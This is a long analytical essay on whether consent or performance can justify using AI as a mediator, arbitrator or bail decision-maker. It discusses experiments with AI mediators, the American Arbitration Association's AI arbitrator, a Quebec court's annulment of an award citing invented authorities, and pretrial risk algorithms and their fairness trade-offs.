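A court can order someone to pay even if he never agreed to let it decide the case. But many disputes over money end without a court order because the parties settle with a mediator's help or agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. Their consent might justify using an AI in either role, which good performance alone cannot do. How much it justifies depends on whether they agreed to a settlement they had read or agreed in advance to accept a decision.

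### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people in the United States play the seller in a dispute by text chat, with GPT-4o always playing the buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing and refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human one and the rest had none.

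The human mediators were crowd workers who had read a short list of reasons to step in, such as deadlock or personal attacks. The AI mediator had nearly the same instructions. After each message, a small version of GPT-5 rated the need for an intervention from one to ten, and if the rating was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote one. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and an apology to show how much it cared about each.

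| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47.3%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 (58.0%) |

The AI did best, but differences this large would arise by chance about half the time if the mediator had no effect (p = .53). A rough calculation from these numbers puts the AI's true failure rate between about 30 percentage points below the novices' and about 8 points above it.

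The result for emotion was clearer. Hale and Gratch used another model, GPT-4.1, to score the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, while human mediators' messages produced no significant change. In disputes without a mediator, negative emotion did not fall significantly at the points where the AI would have stepped in, so the sellers were probably not just calming down by themselves.

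However, when people rated 50 of the messages, their scores correlated moderately with the model's for anger (.58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear (.03). The finding is therefore mainly about anger, and for anger alone the difference between the mediators was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

A mediator can also help by finding trades. Suppose a seller gives 60 points to getting the buyer's review removed, 20 to avoiding a refund and 10 to each of the other issues. The buyer in the experiment gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to keeping the review up. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, they score 117 points between them on those two issues, compared with 34 if there is no refund and the review stays up.

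Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points. This measure is 0 when both sides have identical priorities and rises towards 1 as their priorities diverge. The pair in this example would score about 0.44. A seller with exactly the average preferences would score only about 0.08, which leaves little to trade.

Where there was more room for trades, disputes with an AI mediator tended to produce more joint points than those with a human mediator, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .056). Walking away scored zero, so the points reflect both how often the parties reached a deal and how good it was. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novice mediators. One novice told the parties only that both would have to compromise, while the AI offered specific packages, such as the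 buyer returning a jersey for a full refund and paying for shipping.

### Novices, simulated buyers and other limits

Hale and Gratch acknowledge that they compared the AI mediator with novices and that a model played the buyer. The novices did no better than having no mediator at all, so the AI's advantage over them is weak evidence of how it would compare with an experienced professional. The buyer was also unusually difficult. More than half of the unmediated disputes failed, compared with about one in five in an earlier dataset with the same scenario. The researchers had chosen an AI buyer partly to create conflicts that needed a mediator. Since OpenAI developed both the buyer and the AI mediator, the buyer may also have accepted the mediator's proposals more readily than a person would.

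*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) is an older comparison of GPT-4o with human participants, now mostly of historical interest. It used 50 disputes of four messages each, written for the study. The model and the humans chose from 13 types of intervention that Canada's Department of Justice lists for mediators, and wrote messages to the parties. Evaluators who did not know the source rated the model's choice of intervention at least as good as the human one in 62% of disputes, and its message at least as good in 84%. The 62% includes nine ties; the evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. The human participants were all co-authors of the paper, and neither they nor the evaluators had any experience of mediation.

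The two experiments also reflect different views of good mediation. Tan and colleagues' evaluators marked the human writers down for proposing specific solutions or saying who was at fault, because a mediator perhaps shouldn't do either. Hale and Gratch treat the AI's specific proposals as a likely reason for its success. Mediators differ over whether to suggest terms or only help the parties talk, so the standard "as well as a human mediator" is about as unsettled as "as well as a judge".

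*SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark for LLM mediators, scores them partly by "consensus gain", or how much they help to reduce the disagreement that would otherwise remain. According to the paper, LLM mediators in earlier work resolved only a modest fraction of that disagreement and did much worse when the disputes varied as real conflicts do. Writing a message that evaluators like seems to be easier than bringing two people closer to agreement.

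### Why equal performance counts for more in mediation

If an AI mediator matched a competent human one, the case for using it would be much stronger than the case for an equally good AI judge, because it would not need the premise that good decisions give a decision-maker the right to bind people. A mediator does not decide the dispute, so a party who dislikes the proposed terms can leave and be no worse off than before. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection that a correlation cannot justify an order does not apply either, because a mediator does not issue orders.

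D'Amato's point about computer therapists also fits mediation better than courts. Tan and colleagues note that people use an intermediary only when the dispute is worth more than the intermediary costs. In a quarrel over a jersey, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator is no mediator, so the AI could be useful even if a professional would do better. However, Hale and Gratch could not show that the AI reduced walk-aways compared with having no mediator.

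**Pressure to settle.** The freedom to refuse a settlement protects people less when they need the money. In the experiment, a seller who walked away lost the chance of a bonus of up to $3.00 on top of a $3.50 base payment, and the human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties reached a deal. A tenant who needs her old deposit to pay her next landlord is under the same kind of pressure, with more at stake. If a mediator keeps urging her to take $600 of her $1,500 today, she may feel that she has no choice, even though she is not bound to accept.

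An AI can apply this pressure patiently. In the experiment, it stepped in about seven times per dispute, and it knew exactly how much each side wanted each item. A mediator with that knowledge could find the tenant a deal that pays her by Friday, or could tell the landlord how little the tenant would accept. Human mediators learn such secrets too, so the safeguard in either case is an enforced duty of confidentiality.

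**Unequal bargaining power.** Joint points don't show who benefits, because a deal worth 80 points to one side and 20 to the other counts the same as an even split. In one of Tan and colleagues' disputes, Party A wants Party B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human writer told B that keeping the picture up without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that they would both find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message. It was more polite and may have been better mediation by some standards, but it treated what the human writer considered A's legal right as something to bargain over.

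Unequal power between the parties is more a reason to keep some disputes out of mediation than to keep AI out of it, because human mediators often leave that inequality in place too. The scale of AI mediation is a more specific concern. A retailer that supplied the AI mediator for all its customers' complaints could tilt thousands of settlements slightly in its own favour, and no single customer would be able to tell.

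**Undisclosed AI.** The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment learned only afterwards that their mediator was an AI. The researchers kept them in a waiting room for about five minutes before starting, as if they were waiting for another person. Hiding the AI was reasonable in an experiment, but we still don't know whether people would calm down for a mediator they knew was a machine. Outside the laboratory, concealment would undermine the consent that justifies mediation. People can't refuse an AI they don't know about, and they might tell a human mediator things they would not type into a company's software. This objection applies however well the AI performs, but telling people would remove it.

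### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties give up the freedom to refuse the result before they know what it is. The American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The association trained the system on its own construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled, according to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500.

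The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure.

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for that.
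2. The parties take turns submitting written arguments and evidence. Each has 10 business days per submission.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects to that person for a reason such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.
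5. The AI analyses the main issues for the arbitrator, who can give it feedback, and then drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties see the summaries but never the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft. The association says on its product page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The rules describe the AI's role more clearly. The preliminary decision binds nobody, but the arbitrator starts from it and may have only a few days to check it.

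In its June 2026 article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association justifies the human role by arguing that AI does not bring legal judgment, professional responsibility or accountability to a case as a person does. This argument would still apply even if the AI's drafts were perfect, and it is close to Meliniotis's view that a responsible person must stand behind the result.

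There is little experience to learn from so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by another law firm, reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which attributes them to early testing. But Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the association's estimate as a fall in case length from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a reduction of at least 40%.

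None of these figures measures whether the awards are right. *The AI Arbitrator*, a supportive article on the American Arbitration Association's website, asks whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitral dispute, answers "I do not know", and adds that the only way to find out is to try.

### What agreeing to an arbitrator can justify

A builder who loses $40,000 under an award that a machine drafted, or one day under an award that a machine made alone, has to pay because he agreed to accept the result. He would owe the money for the same reason if a human arbitrator had decided, since she holds no public office and her accuracy gives her no authority over him. In arbitration, the argument from equal performance can therefore rely on a contract instead of its most doubtful premise. The contract also gives the builder a reason to pay, which Tom didn't have. If two neighbours agree to toss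 a coin for a strip of land, the loser can't complain that the result wasn't based on reasons. The builder may still want to know why he owes $40,000 and not $10,000, but before he signs, he can insist on an arbitrator who explains the award.

This argument works best for money and property, because people are generally free to give them away. If the builder may give $40,000 to a stranger, it is hard to see why he may not stake it on a machine's judgment. Quebec law draws a similar line by not allowing arbitration of disputes over family matters or a person's legal status and capacity, as the judge explains in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

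Consent does not make mistakes less harmful, though, and arbitration offers few ways to correct them. The Quebec judgment repeats a rule that courts must let even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stand. Anyone who agrees to an AI arbitrator therefore gives up most chances to challenge its reading of the law. That is no worse than ordinary arbitration if the AI is as accurate as human arbitrators, but the association's figures on speed and cost don't show that it is.

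Even if both parties agree to use an AI arbitrator, a court may not enforce its award. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it was questionable whether this would cover an award that no human had approved. The California Senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. But David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal act. Federal law might therefore protect an agreement to use an AI arbitrator even in a state that bans the practice.

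### Awards that a machine may have written

The parties in the Quebec case had chosen a human arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot. Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. Its contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but the association representing it gave notice nearly three years after the health authority had refused to pay. In August 2025 Jeanniot dismissed the claim as too late, in an award that relied on legal authorities that did not exist. The court annulled the award in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time that a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award.

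The judge annulled the award because the parties had selected Jeanniot from a list of ten names and were entitled to have him make the decision himself. The judge also treated writing reasons as a safeguard, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The court did not find that Jeanniot had reached the wrong result, and a careful arbitrator might have dismissed the claim using real authorities. Osman had also argued that a 90-day limit was contrary to public policy because Quebec law does not let contracts change the period for bringing a lawsuit, but the court rejected this argument because a higher court had already accepted similar notice requirements. Arbitrators in Quebec may still use clerks and AI tools if they remain responsible for the reasons.

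Better AI could resolve the objection about invented authorities, but not the objection to delegation. If Jeanniot had left the decision to a machine, even a flawless award would have broken the same promise. When the parties have agreed to an AI, however, the promise is different, and the court's respect for their choice supports using the machine. The judge's concern that opaque machines could damage public confidence would still apply, because the public is not a party to that agreement.

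Better models would also make secret delegation harder to detect. Invented authorities revealed the delegation in Jeanniot's award, and Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could recognise too much reliance on AI without such mistakes. The American Arbitration Association discloses its use of AI, but its promise of human review is also hard to check. Under its rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's employees as witnesses in any legal proceeding, and they never see the draft. A losing party would therefore struggle to find out whether the arbitrator had studied the case or simply signed the award. Confidential deliberation is normal in arbitration, but here human review is a large part of what the association promises. The association could show the parties, after the award, how the final text differed from the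 draft.

An American case shows how weak the evidence of AI authorship can be. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Steam, claimed that anticompetitive conduct by the platform's owner, Valve, had cost him $3,266.72. He lost in arbitration in January 2025 and asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly outsourced his role to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia alleged that the 29-page award appeared 15 days after the final brief, over the holidays, and contained statements about other companies that were not in the record. He also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip.

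LaPaglia also relied on a ChatGPT assessment that a machine had probably written the award. The Volokh Conspiracy called his claim "iffy", partly for that reason. The statements from outside the record are better evidence of an error, but a human arbitrator can make that error too.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was too small for a federal court to hear it as a dispute between parties from different states, which requires more than $75,000. Even if LaPaglia had won triple damages in the arbitration, he would have received only $9,800.16.

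### Consent in standard contracts

LaPaglia agreed to arbitrate by accepting the Steam Subscriber Agreement. Consent of this kind is weak because a customer usually can't negotiate the clause, may well not have read it, and accepts it before knowing what the dispute will be about. A roofing contractor who agrees to the AI arbitrator after a client has refused to pay knows what the dispute is about and that a machine will draft the decision. He also could have chosen a human arbitrator instead. Only consent like the contractor's helps to answer an objection to machines.

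Most of today's users of the AI arbitrator probably resemble the contractor, but that could change. According to Bloomberg Government, the association expects the tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to use the AI arbitrator before or after a dispute arises. An employer could therefore include the agreement in the papers a new employee signs on her first day. If she later claimed unpaid wages, a court might well consider her bound, but her signature would be almost no evidence that she had accepted a machine's judgment on her wages.

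She might not even be able to ask a court whether her consent was valid. In December 2025 a federal judge in California left it to the arbitrator to decide whether a contract was valid, in the case of a minor who had disowned all her contracts with the games company Moon Active (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*). If the arbitrator were an AI, it would decide whether the person had agreed to let it settle the dispute. Courts do not always let the arbitrator decide this question. A district judge found that another games company, AviaGames, had an unconscionable arbitration agreement, which roughly means one too unfair to enforce, and that the clause giving such questions to the arbitrator was unconscionable too. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025) heard the company's appeal.

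Cost can also make a choice less free. The AI arbitrator's $2,500 fee would have been about three-quarters of LaPaglia's claimed losses, although the award can require the other side to pay it. A consumer service would have to be much cheaper. If human arbitration stayed expensive, few people with small claims could afford to use their right to a human arbitrator. The AI might still be better for them than no remedy, but that argument would rest on access to a remedy, not on consent.

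The association's rules already contain an option that would suit such people better. The parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, so each side reads it before deciding whether to accept it. This brings arbitration close to mediation, and a consumer would know what she was agreeing to. But a company that lost could ignore the award, and the customer would have to start again somewhere else.

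## Algorithms and pretrial release: liberty and equality

People who use an AI mediator or arbitrator have usually agreed to do so, but someone the police have just arrested has not, and she may spend weeks in jail before a court decides whether she is guilty. Without her consent, the case for letting a machine decide whether to release her has to rest on how well the machine performs. Bail offers some of the best evidence about performance because the judge's decision depends on a forecast, and later events often show whether the forecast was right.

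### The bail decision

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release her on her own recognizance, meaning on a promise to return to court. The judge can also set cash bail, a sum she must deposit to go free, or order her to stay in jail. The hearing does not settle guilt or punishment. In most states, the judge considers the risks that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. New York law required judges to consider only the first of these risks.

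In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) chose bail to test whether machine learning could improve on judges because the task is concrete, American courts have made millions of bail decisions, and jail obviously prevents flight. The judge doesn't know whether a particular defendant would flee if released, but past cases can help estimate the probability.

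Courts already use software for such forecasts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive, scores a defendant on her age and eight facts about her criminal history. It does not use race or gender. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some courts also use in sentencing, uses a formula that its owner keeps secret. Both tools are closer to a weighted checklist than to an LLM. The review in *Man and machine* found only one crime-risk system in use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

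### The New York study

Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges for a release decision between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then tested it on defendants who were not in the training data. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe the method in detail in a working paper with the same title.

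The judges' decisions conflicted most with the algorithm's predictions for the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

It is harder to predict what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges jail every young man with a visible gang tattoo, but the records do not mention tattoos. The young men they release will tend to behave well. An algorithm that learns from those releases will rate young men as safe and recommend releasing the ones with tattoos too, and nothing in the data will reveal the mistake.

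Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they used the fact that defendants come before lenient or strict judges more or less by chance. They had records of how defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges later behaved, and used these records to estimate what would have happened if courts had jailed more of those defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk. The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than the lenient judges', which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. The extra people the stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, so these judges had not just set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

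For the second method, which produced the famous estimate, the researchers assumed that each jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, then simulated a court that released people strictly by predicted risk. Such a court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates, or reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number. The researchers report these results as changes in "crime," which in the New York figures means failure to appear in court.

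The tattoo problem could inflate this estimate, so Kleinberg and colleagues also calculated a worst case. They assumed that every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. This lowered the possible reduction in jailing to 18.5%, according to *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, an article that uses the study to argue for AI in bail decisions. That is less than half the original estimate but still a large number of people.

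The judges seem to have erred partly because they were inconsistent. When the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, releasing people in the order it predicted produced better results than the judges' real decisions. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's appearance or their own mood, they apparently made worse decisions more often than better ones. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were likely to release high-risk defendants with minor charges and detain low-risk defendants with serious ones.

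### Where later studies disagree

A release that looks like a bad forecast may be a deliberate choice. A judge who frees a 19-year-old with a 50% chance of missing court may know the odds and think jail is worse for someone that age. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test to separate mistakes from preferences. The test checks whether any set of preferences and private information could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's forecasts were accurate. If none could, the judge must be forecasting badly.

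Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York records. At least 20% of them failed. Their clearest mistakes concerned defendants at the two extremes, because they did not distinguish enough between very safe and very risky people. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle of the range. Because 20% is a minimum, the other judges may not forecast well either. But this finding supports a much weaker conclusion than one might draw from Kleinberg and colleagues, whose algorithm did better in simulation than each of the 25 busiest judges.

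The test also assumes that facts missing from the records, such as whether a defendant is married, affect only the judge's forecast and not how much the judge minds jailing her. If that is false, some of the apparent mistakes reflect the judge's preferences.

Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing only the judges who had failed. They tried different values for the harm of jailing someone unnecessarily, and a statistical rule did better than those judges for most of them. Over one range of values, it did no better or did worse. *Man and machine* reports that the benefits were more ambiguous when the rule replaced every judge. So even with good forecasts, whether a machine decides as well as a judge depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have returned to court.

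Randomised trials avoid some of the problems of old records. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first real-world trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected hearings and withheld them in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They counted cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved well on release without it, and release without bail as an error if the defendant then misbehaved. The judge made errors at the same rate with the PSA as without it.

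More importantly for the question of replacement, the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse, though results from models available in 2024 are weak evidence about today's.

A second trial, in Utah, suggests the opposite about harshness. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties there. The table compares the two places when the judge had not seen the PSA, with figures given as percentages of all cases.

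| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| PSA recommended against simple release, judge released | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more cash bail in Wisconsin and much less in Utah. The scores use the same formula everywhere, but each place turns them into recommendations by its own rules and has its own judges. The Utah judges also decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or her lawyer. These raw comparisons do not show whether the judges or the PSA was right in Utah, because they leave out what people who received cash bail would have done without it.

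Judges within one court can differ almost as much. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in the Houston area. Small decision trees could reproduce most of an individual magistrate's decisions. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. For a defendant that young, which of the two magistrates heard the case could matter more than anything in her record.

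Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined cases in which judges overrode a bail algorithm, and *Man and machine* reports that some of those judges did better than its recommendations. Together, the studies support a fairly narrow version of the first premise. A well-built algorithm could probably have forecast missed court dates better than many New York judges did a decade ago. The studies do not support replacing judges with whatever tool a court already has.

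### Equal treatment of two groups

Average performance also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose a court uses a risk score for two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. The score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
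| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Harmless people in the group | 50 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 40% | 10% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. The score seems even-handed in other respects, since a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the same share of reoffenders is flagged in each.

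Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, which statisticians call the predictive value. Rearranging the formula for predictive value in Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives

false positive rate = t × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v].

For the first group this is 0.6 × 1 × 0.667, or 40%. For the second it is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.667, or 10%. Only the middle term differs, and it depends only on the rate of reoffending. If t and v are the same for both groups, the false positive rates must differ unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or every flag is correct.

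Suppose the designers require a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If the score still flags 60% of reoffenders in each, 86% of the people flagged in the first group will reoffend, against 60% in the second. If the designers also want that share to be 60% in both groups, the score can flag only 15% of reoffenders in the first group, against 60% in the second. Using a different cut-off for each group can change which of these measures is unequal but cannot make them all equal, and two people with the same predicted risk may then be treated differently because of their group.

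This conflict lay behind a famous dispute about COMPAS. As the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts, ProPublica found that the tool made about as many errors overall for Black defendants as for white ones in Broward County, Florida. But among people who were not rearrested, it was more likely to rate Black defendants as high-risk. Pollanen's analysis of the violence scores from the same county found false positive rates of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

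Human judges can't escape the conflict, because the formula applies no matter who or what does the flagging. If a judge flagged 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people flagged would in fact reoffend, the judge would also wrongly flag 20 people in one group and eight in the other. Judges can also add inequalities that the arithmetic does not require. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimates that differences in the risk of misconduct explain only about a third of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City, and attributes the rest to the unequal effect of judges' decisions.

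An algorithm at least lets people see the choices. In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a rule that released every racial group at the same rate still cut missed court dates by 23%. Another rule kept missed dates at the judges' level and jailed 40.8% fewer Black and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants. A legislature could compare such options before adopting one, which it can't do with the unspoken preferences of several hundred judges. But when the researchers' basic algorithm jailed defendants at the same rate as the judges, the make-up of the jail population was almost unchanged. Minority groups made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges.

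The data can be unequal as well. Courts usually measure reoffending by arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. Pollanen models two groups in which 3% of people will commit a violent offence. Harmless people in one group have more recorded "risk factors" only because the police watch them more closely. In his example, 64% of the people flagged in the less policed group would commit a violent offence, compared with 11% in the other. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't restore the missing information. Better data might, so this objection depends on how well the algorithm performs. The arithmetical conflict, however, would remain unless predictions were perfect. It is no reason to prefer human judges, because they are subject to it too.

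### If the forecasts are accurate

Even if these measurement problems were solved and the probabilities were accurate, 40 of every 100 people rated at a 60% risk would not go on to offend. A court that detained all 100 would jail those 40 because of what others like them would do. Sonja Starr, a legal scholar whom Pollanen cites, has questioned whether statistics about groups can justify punishing an individual.

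A prediction of violent crime is much less likely to be right, because violent crime is rare. In most places, police arrest only 2–5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. If 30 of 1,000 defendants would be violent, a tool with COMPAS's error rates in Broward County would flag about 12 of them, along with about 89 of the other 970. Only one flag in eight would be right. Pollanen points out that federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness before detention, a standard that judges in a survey put at about 75%.

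The usual reply is that judges generalise too. If a judge detains a woman because she missed two hearings last year, he is relying on what people who miss hearings tend to do. Any evidence about her future must work this way, including his impression of her character. But a human can also consider facts outside the record, such as whether she missed both hearings because she was in hospital. Manchanda and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain, and all of them involved errors on forms, charges from elsewhere or details missing from the data. They conclude that people will always need a human to turn to.

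This reply divides the objection into two complaints. The first, that the machine overlooked the hospital stay, is performance-dependent, because a system that could take in her explanation would meet it. The second is that nobody should lose her liberty because of a probability, and no improvement to the system would answer that. But the second complaint applies equally to human judges, so it is an argument against detaining people on forecasts at all. Replacing the judge would also leave open how likely a future crime must be to justify detention. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson has raised this question, and Pollanen notes that the law still has no agreed answer.

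A related objection is that a risk score treats a defendant as a hazard rather than a person who can decide what to do. Release on recognizance depends on her promise to return and assumes she can keep it, but a score based on her age and record gives that promise no weight. Forecasting behavior is not insulting in itself, since insurers forecast accidents without denying that drivers control their cars. But a jailed defendant loses the chance to prove the forecast wrong by returning to court. That lost chance is also why Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison was so difficult, since there are no data on whether jailed defendants would have returned.

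That is a real loss, but a human judge who jails her inflicts the same one. A defender of human judges might add that a promise needs someone to receive it, and that facing a judge is different from clicking a box. That may be true for some defendants. But the Utah defendants never met the judge who set their bail, so on this view their system had already lost what was valuable in a human decision.

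Courts also pursue more than one aim. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that it would be "foolish" to claim an improvement in sentencing just from predicting reoffending better, because sentences also serve retribution and deterrence and may take account of remorse. These aims can conflict. Young people, for example, reoffend more often, which raises their risk scores, but many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study which found that strictly following Virginia's sentencing tool would have meant relatively longer sentences for young defendants, which might be wrong even if the tool's forecasts were accurate.

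Even bail decisions have effects that a forecast of flight leaves out. Pretrial detention can cause people to lose their jobs and make a conviction more likely. A risk score also predicts only what will happen if the court releases someone without bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues distinguish people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whom cash bail would keep out of trouble, people who would offend either way and people whom bail would push into crime. A risk score can't separate people whom bail would keep out of trouble from people who would offend either way, because both would offend if released without it. It also can't identify people whom bail would push into crime, because they look the same as people who would stay out of trouble either way. The researchers propose "triage scores" that compare the results of each possible decision and put a value on each result, including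 needless detention.

Such scores could combine several aims in one calculation, but someone would still have to decide how many missed court dates are worth a month of an innocent person's liberty. Judges now make that trade-off case by case and rarely state it. If a legislature set it openly, the decision might be more democratic, but it would still be a moral choice that more accurate predictions could not settle.

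Supporters of algorithms answer all these objections by saying that human judges also predict, and do it worse. The first half is plainly true of bail. The second has good support in New York and little in Dane County. Nor are existing tools always far ahead of ordinary people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. (They learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges don't, and later studies without this feedback found people less accurate, according to *Man and machine*.)

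Where the second half is true, it is a strong argument about liberty. If a court is going to detain people based on forecasts anyway, a less accurate forecaster will lead it to jail more people needlessly, and knowing that a human made the mistake does little for them. The reply can justify the choice of forecaster, but it can't show that a one-in-eight chance of violence is enough to jail somebody.

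### The limits set in *State v. Loomis*

In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided how far a court may rely on a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

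Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy because the company kept the formula secret. The score relied on information about groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. It also took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the forecasts more accurate. Men and women reoffend at different rates, and a tool that ignores the difference can overstate the risk for women.

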